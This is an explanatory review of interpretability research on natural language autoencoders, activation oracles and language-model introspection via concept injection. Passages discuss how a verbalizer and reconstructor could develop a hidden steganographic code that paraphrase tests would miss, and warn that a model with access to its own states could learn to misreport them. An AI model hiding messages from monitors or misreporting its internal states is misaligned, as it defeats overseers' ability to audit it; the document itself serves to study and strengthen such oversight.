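An oracle can learn only from activations that someone already knows something about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They judge an explanation by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it, as you might check a translation by having someone else translate it back.

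A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both made from the target model M. Suppose h is an activation from layer l of M, scaled to length 1.

The verbalizer has the same architecture as M. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, in which h, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token's input vector. It then generates an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.

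The reconstructor keeps only the first l layers of M and takes only z as input. A learned affine map (a table of weights plus a constant) converts its layer-l activation at the last token into AR(z), its estimate of h.

Both are trained to reduce the reconstruction loss

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E means the average over many activations and the explanations written for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

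FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed h̄ would have a loss of 0.8 and an FVE of 0. If the text reduces the loss to 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This training fails if it starts with two plain copies of M, because the verbalizer has never seen a layer-l activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each truncated text and writes a summary of the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce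 the activation from the summary. The FVE after this stage is usually about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are informed guesses about the activation, and the researchers accept that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

The main training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of each activation.
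3. Have the reconstructor estimate the activation from each explanation.
4. Update both models at the same time. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error. The verbalizer takes one step of reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as its reward.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate word choices, and the error can't be passed back through them in the usual way. For the open models, training used GRPO, a method that compares explanations of the same activation with each other. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18, the average is 0.24, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write text like the third and less likely to write text like the first.

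The reward also includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p(w) is the verbalizer's probability of writing w as the next token, and q(w) is a reference model's probability. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every token and grows as they diverge. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) applies the same method to a smaller model and uses the model from the end of the warm start as the reference.

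The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows as training goes on. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. He trained the two halves on Qwen3-8B, first on LatentQA and token prediction, then using GRPO with a KL penalty. His reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, which is easier to reach than an FVE of 0.8. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a squared distance of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4, which would make the FVE only 0.5 in the example above.

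### Why the text stays readable

The reconstruction loss has no term for whether the text is readable or true, so the verbalizer is rewarded for any string of tokens that helps the reconstructor. In one of Chalnev's examples, the target model read a problem about Alice giving away apples, and the verbalizer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. Errors like this did little damage to reconstruction. When he rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, the nearest original was the right one 95.7% of the time. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about the people and objects in the text.

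The descriptions also left out information that the activations contained. For sums with two-digit answers, a linear probe read the first digit of the answer every time, but none of the 50 descriptions gave the full answer. Probes beat the descriptions on all six of Chalnev's classification tasks. He concludes that someone who knows the question in advance should train a probe.

A more worrying possibility is that the two models develop a private code, which researchers call steganography. The code could be gibberish, or ordinary sentences in which, say, the order of the points carries the real message. In early experiments without a warm start, some of Fraser-Taliente's verbalizers did end up writing garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start prevents this by teaching the verbalizer to write coherent summaries before the reward applies, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving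 away from them.

To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstructor did. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points, or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap didn't grow during training. Rewriting them for coherence and cutting them to two or three sentences lowered it much more. Those two changes also remove content, including contradictory claims, so one would expect a drop even without any code.

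These tests make a code based on word choice or order unlikely, but they are much weaker against a code based on topics. If a verbalizer had learned to mention weddings whenever the target was in some unrelated state, the French translation would mention weddings too, and the reconstructor would do just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the quality of the writing declined steadily, and they think enough further training would probably produce a code.

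An NLA can also get a good reconstruction by copying the input. NLAs sometimes quote the text word for word, though they can't reproduce all of a text that is longer than the explanation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether verbalizers in general do more than restate the input.

### A model that answered in Russian

The best example of what an NLA can add comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts entirely in English. In one conversation, the prompt mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian, so the word "vodka" was an obvious possible cause.

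When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the conversation, its explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The explanations suggested that Claude had become fixated on the idea that the user's native language was Russian, not English. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian.

They then counted the languages mentioned in the NLA's explanations of five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the explanations persistently mentioned the language of Claude's reply well before the reply began. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA did not just tend to mention foreign languages in general.

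Because Claude seemed to choose a language from so little evidence, the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. If someone had translated a Russian user's prompt into English but left the reply in Russian, the model would learn that some English prompts call for Russian answers, and that it should look for faint signs of which ones. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this kind.

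Without the NLA's text, the researchers might not have looked for mistranslated prompts. The champagne test and the faulty data would have been convincing even if the NLA were unreliable, although only retraining the model without those examples could show that they were the whole cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way, as an easy source of hypotheses to test by other means, partly because the explanations often include false details. They also have other evidence for the method, since edited explanations can change a model's behaviour and NLAs helped automated auditors find a hidden motive.

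### Asking a question or reading a description

An activation oracle would have been less useful in the Russian case, because someone would have had to ask whether the model thought the user was Russian before there was any reason to suspect it. A "yes" would also have been weak evidence, since the question contains the hypothesis and an oracle can agree just because the hypothesis sounds likely. If an NLA mentions Russian without being asked a question, it has no such hint to follow.

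When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles by fine-tuning them on Pan's data, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In one test, they compared the open question "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which suggests a reason. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one of these oracles produced a confident, made-up story about brand names being easy to remember.

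An oracle can also infer something that the target model never inferred. Anthropic's post gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user without combining them. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might combine these facts and answer "Irish". An operator would then wrongly believe that the model had inferred the user's nationality. An NLA can make the same mistake, because its verbalizer is also a capable language model.

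Because an NLA's descriptions are unprompted, they may omit the one thing the operator cares about, and an omission doesn't show that the activation lacks that information. NLAs are also slow, generating about 500 tokens of text for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An operator with a specific question about many activations would do better with an oracle, or with a probe if there are labelled examples.

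### Better questions for the oracles

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the published oracles for Qwen3 in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They found that many answers were too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles often made up specifics when pressed for them.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem partly to the LatentQA examples, which often encourage guessing by asking about a detail of a complicated prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations. To replace these examples, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought, the reasoning that the target model writes out before it answers. Claude split it in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations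 there. An oracle that only reconstructs the nearby text should do badly on such questions.

Changing this dataset alone raised the average score on AObench, Bauer and colleagues' new set of tests for oracles, from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing would score 0. They then raised it to 0.435 by giving the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, training it to predict text that the target model had written itself, and doubling the strength of the injected activation. A score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. A score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement from a very low starting point. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in usability.

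Some of the earlier failures were partly due to how the oracles were measured. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when a random sycophantic case was compared with a random non-sycophantic one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

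Operators can also get more reliable answers from an oracle by repeating a question and keeping only the answers that recur. On the Taboo task, with the activation of a single token as input, oracles named the secret word 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each case and kept a word only if it appeared in at least eight. This left 19.4% of the cases, and in those the word was right 94.3% of the time. Repetition wouldn't filter out mistakes that the oracle makes consistently.

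When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for one narrow task, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Google DeepMind had a similar experience with sparse autoencoders. The advantage of an oracle is that one model can answer many questions, but there is little evidence that it reads any particular property better than a simpler tool.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

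Operators often have versions of a model from before and after further training, and want to know what changed. They can run both versions on the same prompt and subtract the earlier model's activation from the later one's. This cancels much of the prompt's contribution, so the difference should reflect the training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs can describe such differences, even though they were trained only on whole activations.

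The first test was whether NLAs can handle arithmetic on activations. In the classic example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" should give something close to "queen". The test used about 30,000 analogies in four models. When the activations came from the words themselves, the NLA's description named the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. Some answers might have come from the last word alone, since "Baghdad" suggests "Iraq" without any arithmetic. The rate was still 77–82% after excluding the cases where that happened.

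An NLA trained on the original model usually also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions. The clearest exceptions were Llama-3.3-70B, where FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret, and a version of Qwen2.5 trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, where the NLA was no longer usable.

For Taboo models, the NLA's descriptions of the difference included the secret word for most of the 20 words. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the researchers could often find the word before the model had written anything. But they had to compare the results across models, because "book" and "song" appeared in the descriptions whatever the secret word was.

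Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the NLA further on differences, with a bonus whenever its text contained the right word. They trained it on six Taboo models and tested it on seven others with different secrets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The NLA seldom named another model's secret, so it had learned more than to list common nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

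NLAs did less well when the change was a broad tendency. Three models had received further training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice. An automated agent used each method's output to work out what had changed, and a grader scored its conclusion from 1 to 5. The average was 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 1.80 when the agent could only question the models. The Activation Difference Lens, which combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering, scored 3.55 without a trained verbalizer. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the genre of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned finance only in passing, so the agent mistook the genre for the main finding.

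### Better reconstruction and better explanations

Bazzani and Mossing asked whether the training that improves an NLA's reconstructions also makes it more useful to auditors. They used Qwen3-8B as the target and began with knowledge that the model has but doesn't report well. Qwen had to identify the native language of an English essay's writer, out of nine options, from either the essay itself or only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations on the essay. They ran the same comparison on the age of bloggers and the period of old books, with 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the original text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so these tests suit only weaker models.

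For six of the Taboo words, activations from earlier layers revealed the secret more reliably than those from layer 24, the layer the NLA was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbalizer 28 layers at once, along with a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also had Claude reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. With both changes, the NLA beat the original on most tests and made fewer false claims. It did no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

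When Bazzani and Mossing applied the reward for true claims throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Where the original named a Korean club at the wrong university, the new version referred to an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Even the short version of the reward raised a vagueness score from 3.2 to 3.6.

An NLA can describe the average of up to 256 tokens' activations, which takes less compute than describing each one. This worked for information spread over many tokens. When Qwen had invented a fact because a tool was broken, the descriptions mentioned the invention more often as more tokens were averaged, until the averaged span was longer than the invented passage. But a Taboo model's secret word, which shows up mainly at the start of the reply, faded as the span grew.

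The FVE was a poor guide to all this. One version of the NLA, given activations from 12 consecutive tokens, reached an FVE of about 0.8, but it quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the original NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached 0.64, so most of a good FVE could come from quotation.

Longer training also had mixed effects. Every test score rose sharply over the first 100 rounds. Between rounds 100 and 500, the NLA's reconstructions kept improving and it got better at revealing secret words, but it got worse at describing how Qwen had solved a maths problem and at conveying when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer has limited space and fills it with whatever helps most to rebuild one activation. The method behind an answer may contribute very little to the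 reconstruction, even if it is what the auditor most wants to know.

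## The case for asking the system itself

Activation oracles and NLAs usually begin as copies of the target model. If a copy can interpret the target well, an operator might do just as well by questioning the target itself. A system carries out its own computation, so its reports could be more accurate than an outsider's, or at least easier to get. The post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* describes the appeal of being able to ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its workings.

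Barez and colleagues see asking a system to explain itself as a continuation of programs like MYCIN. A language model has no rules to print, so its self-reports can be informative only if its internal states contain information about the computation, such as an intermediate plan, and the model can put that information into words. Many who favour this approach expect models to need training to do it well.

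### Predicting and describing its own behaviour

A model's behaviour is the easiest thing to ask it about. *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) compared two models, M1 and M2. M1 learned to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and M2 learned to predict M1's answers from records of M1's behaviour. If those records contained everything relevant about M1, M2 should have done just as well. In tests with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3 models, M1 predicted its own answers better than M2 did, even after the researchers deliberately changed M1's behaviour. The method failed on more complex tasks.

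Models can also describe habits that nobody has described to them. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices that never mentioned risk. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, obtained numbers as well as adjectives. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options according to randomly generated weights. With invented numbers, a model choosing between flats might learn to score each one as

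score = 0.7 × light + 0.2 × size − 0.4 × rent

and pick the higher score. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Further training made the reports more accurate, including reports about decisions that the models had not learned through fine-tuning.

Since the weights were random, a model couldn't have produced them from general information about what people want in a flat. The information had to come from what training had changed in the network. But an outsider with a record of the choices could also estimate the weights by ordinary regression. The self-report saves the operator that work, but it contains nothing the operator couldn't learn from the choices.

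A model could also predict its own behaviour without observing its internal states. M1 could work out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then describe that answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore calls such abilities self-modelling or self-simulation, and reserves "introspection" for reports on internal states.

### What a genuine report requires

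Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, sets four conditions for introspection, including that the report be accurate and that it depend causally on the state it describes. A model's output that it is a transformer-based language model meets the first of these but not the second, because the model learned the phrase in training and would produce it whatever state it was in.

The third condition is that the influence must not pass through text the model has already written. A model that researchers have steered towards one topic may notice after a few sentences that it keeps returning to that topic, but anyone else reading those sentences would notice the same thing.

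Finally, the model must register the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate the concept "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation makes the word "love" likely. If they instead ask whether it notices an unexpected thought, making "love" more likely is not enough to produce a "yes". Lindsey accepts that this second kind of question provides only indirect evidence that the model meets the condition.

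### Injecting a concept

Concept injection adds a known concept to a model's activations and asks whether the model notices. Because the researcher chose the concept, there is a correct answer to compare with the report. Lindsey's main experiment had four steps:

1. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust." and recorded the activation on the last token before its response. Subtracting the average activation for other words left v, the part specific to dust.
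2. Lindsey then added v to the residual stream at the same layer, so that each activation h became h + αv, where α is the injection strength. The injection began at the line break before the question and continued through the response. In Claude Opus 4.1 it worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers, at a strength of 2 or 4.
3. The prompt introduced the user as an interpretability researcher who could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and would do so on half the trials. It asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
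4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the responses. A success had to be coherent, answer yes, name the right concept, and report the detection before mentioning the concept.

The last requirement rules out cases where the model reads its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then changed its answer.

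At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. The other production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded less often, and their success rates weren't strongly related to capability. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey ran the tests before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, so the figures don't describe current models.

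None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. A false-positive rate of 3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty, so the true rate is low but not necessarily zero. If half of all trials had an injection, and a model answered yes on 20% of those and never on the others, a yes would be conclusive, but a no would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

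Versions of the models trained to avoid refusals sometimes had high false-positive rates, and no base model (one trained only to predict text) did better than chance.

To check whether injection simply makes a model more likely to answer yes to anything, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have said yes just so it could talk about the injected word, so a variant of the prompt let it talk about any concept when it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

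The evidence from smaller models is weaker. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the yes/no test could not separate introspection from a general shift towards "yes". But the model could judge which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, at least when the injection was in an early layer.

Lindsey also found a case where a model seems to consult its earlier states without being asked to. The researchers wrote "bread" as the assistant's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When they had injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own, and it invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, did not make it accept the word more often. The model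 therefore seems to compare the reply with what it had been about to say.

A correct report can come with invented details, which is a problem for an operator. When Opus 4.1 detected a vector for text in capital letters, it correctly connected it with shouting, but added that the thought was "overly intense". The experiment cannot confirm the second claim. Reports were also rare when the prompt was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with just 2 of 50 injections leading to a response that suggested introspection.

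### A signal that fades before the output

A model may register an injected concept even when its output denies the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The only remaining trace was in the stored results for earlier tokens, which a transformer attends to when processing later ones. They had also fixed the assistant's earlier reply, so it could not contain clues about the injection.

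They ended the prompt with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". This can reveal an effect too small to notice in a few sampled answers. The figures are averages over nine concepts, including bread, love and programming:

| Prompt | Nothing injected | Concept injected |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

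The document explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones in a transformer, and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The document raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false positives by only 0.6 percentage points. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this version of the question.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then applied the logit lens at each layer. The readings for injected and ordinary runs began to differ at about layer 48. After an injection, the reading for "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Someone reading only the output would have concluded that the model had not detected the injection.

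The model's activations also contained information about which concept had been injected. Always picking correctly from nine equally likely concepts would convey log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and picking at random would convey none. The best prompt yielded 1.66 bits. The readings identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this may show only that the injected concept persisted, not that the model recognised it as an injection.

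Injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it moved the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. The wording also mattered a great deal. With a poetic document about attention, the probability of "yes" was 47% even without injection. Falsely telling the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so it probably couldn't identify what they had done to it.

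The best prompt for one model also didn't suit another. The document on introspection raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. An operator could find the right prompt by testing it on known injections, but couldn't run the same check on a state that nobody had planted.

### How the detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the circuit that detects injected concepts. They worked mainly on Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, and injected concepts at layer 37. They broke down the MLP layers' computation into sparse features, much as researchers do to build attribution graphs, and found two groups of features that explain much of the detection.

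One group of features, called evidence carriers, lies mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each contributing only a little, and they respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of subject in informal text.

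The other group, the gates, is in later layers and pushes the model towards answering "No". The gates are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes". When Macar and colleagues restored the gates' usual activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate activity into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time.

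This supports Lindsey's claim that the reports depend on internal states, and makes a simple bias towards answering "yes" an unlikely explanation. It also shows that the ability is limited, because the gates detect an anomaly while largely separate machinery in later layers names the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, reports a similar split in other open models, which could detect an anomaly but often made up what it was about. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), suspect that such models detect anomalies in general, including unusual input.

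The circuit appears to develop late in training. Gemma's base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, still could not tell the difference after learning to imitate example answers, but could after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and favours the better one. Macar and colleagues reproduced this with several kinds of preference data, so the ability doesn't seem to require examples about introspection.

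Training may also teach models to deny what they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that mediates refusals. At an injection strength of 2, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false positives also rose from 0 to 7.3%. They then trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added the same vector at every use. On 100 new concepts, it raised the rate at which the model detected the concept by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate at which it also named the concept correctly by 54.7, without any false positives. They think the vector mostly makes the model more assertive about what it had already detected.

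An injected vector is artificial, however, and operators want to know about states that arise on their own. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found some overlap in how models report the two. In models trained to report signals from their own processing, the components that detect anomalies also contributed to these reports.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) is less encouraging about models without such training. Researchers induced a pain-like state that changed a model's behaviour, and they could decode the state at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. But when they asked the model without training it to do so, using many different questions, it reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control conditions.

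### Training a model to explain its own computations

If models have information that they don't report, operators could train them to report it. This requires correct answers to train on, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took theirs from existing interpretability tools. They fine-tuned one model, the explainer, to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

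- **What does this feature respond to?** The explainer receives a feature's direction in place of a word and describes the inputs that activate it. For the target Llama-3.1-8B, the features came from a sparse autoencoder and the correct descriptions from Neuronpedia.
- **What would happen if this activation changed?** Li and colleagues gave the target a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and patched in activations from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether its answer changed, and to what. The explainer had to predict both.
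- **Did this part of the input matter?** The target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". Li and colleagues removed the hint to see whether the answer changed, and the explainer had to predict the result.

Training made the correct answer E more likely for each question q by reducing the loss

L = −E_q[log p(E | q)]

where E_q means the average over questions and p is the probability the explainer gives to the answer. The target stayed fixed. When a model explains "itself" in these experiments, a fine-tuned copy is explaining the original. Li and colleagues accept that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but think it more useful to explain the model as it was.

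For the first kind of question, they compared several explainers of Llama-3.1-8B on features left out of training. They also tested the explainers on two kinds of input absent from training, whole activations and differences between two activations. A language model scored how closely a description matched the Neuronpedia label. The other scores are simulator correlations, and all scores are out of 100.

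| Explainer | Features, judged | Features, simulated | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's copy) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
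| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, no training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The copy did much better than Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, especially on whole activations. It also did better than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B on almost every measure. Both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B did worse than SelfIE on whole activations.

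Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the target for the other two kinds of question. An answer counted as an exact match only if the explainer correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patched activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

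The untrained model predicted that removing a hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the true figure was about half. Models also often leave such hints out of their written reasoning. Training made a large difference, but the copy's success with hints is not strong evidence of access to internal states, because it could answer the question with and without the hint and compare the results, much as M1 may have done in Binder's experiment. Llama would do worse with this method simply because it often gives different answers from Qwen.

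The strongest practical result is that a copy needs few examples. Li and colleagues trained explainers on 0.8% of the available features, or 1,024 per layer. The Llama copy reached 71% of its final score from the judge, compared with 35% for Qwen. That is about 54 points, close to the 58.5 scored by reusing the label of the most similar training feature when every feature was available. On the other three measures, the copy already did better than that method did with all the data. Correct descriptions are hard to produce, so a copy that needs about a hundredth as many would save an operator a lot of work.

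The training answers also limit what the explainer can learn, because it learns to reproduce the results of outside tools. It can, however, smooth out some of their noise. On the simulator test, the copy's descriptions scored 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the Neuronpedia labels themselves. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

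### Similarity or self-knowledge

Llama-3-8B, a separate model, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did. If the advantage came from being the same system, Llama-3-8B should have done worse. Li and colleagues think the advantage depends on how similar the two models' activations are.

An explainer receives a vector from the target model and must describe what it represents. If the explainer's own layers use nearly the same direction for "city names" as the target does, it can already process the vector as city names and only needs to learn to describe it. An explainer that uses a different direction must also learn to map the target's direction to its own. This would explain why Qwen needed so many more examples.

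The 70B model provides the most direct test. Its activations have a different length from the target's, so it needs a projection, a table of weights that converts one kind of vector into the other. Li and colleagues compared a projection that started with random weights to one they had first trained to bring the target's activation on a text close to the 70B model's own activation on the same text. This alignment raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. On the simulator test for features, the aligned model did as well as the target's copy. A different model could therefore gain much of the copy's advantage by learning to convert the target's activations into its own.

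Similarity may also explain part of Binder's result. If models predict each other better the more alike they are, each model will predict itself best, because it is most like itself. To be evidence of special access, a model's score at predicting itself would have to be even higher than this trend implies. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song and colleagues, tested for this. They asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. After allowing for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

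Binder's models were trained in self-prediction and Song's were not, so the two results don't contradict each other. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes distinguishing introspection from similarity more directly, by checking whether a model's self-report uses the same computational structure as the decision it describes. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

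An operator may not need the system's access to its own states to be exclusive. Lindsey favours a definition, also from Song and colleagues, on which introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A copy of the target is the most similar explainer available, and it requires no projection and relatively few examples. But an operator who questions the deployed system, rather than a copy trained on verified answers, also depends on the system's honesty. Lindsey warns that a model with better access to its own states could learn to misreport them, in which case interpretability might be used mainly to detect lies in self-reports.

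## The case that fluent explanations do not describe what the system does

A model might misreport its internal states on purpose, as Lindsey warns, but an explanation can also be false without any deception. Sceptics argue that the usual ways of producing explanations put little pressure on them to be true. The argument has three steps:

1. People and training procedures favour explanations that please a reader or pass a test.
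2. Many false texts would please the reader or pass the test just as well.
3. An explanation's success therefore doesn't show that it truly describes what the system does.

How an explanation is tested depends on the method. Someone who rates a chatbot's account of its reasoning can judge whether the account makes sense, but not whether it accurately describes the computation. Developers of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, mostly reward correct final answers. Training rewards an NLA's verbalizer when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from its text.

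### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply the argument to NLAs. They divide a description into an identifying clause, which contains enough information to locate an activation, and a characterizing clause, which states what the activation does. Their example describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state, and the reconstructor may not need the characterizing claim about softening bad news.

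An ordinary label can also identify the right thing while describing it wrongly. If a visitor asks where the koala bear is, a zookeeper will point to the right animal, although koalas are marsupials, not bears.

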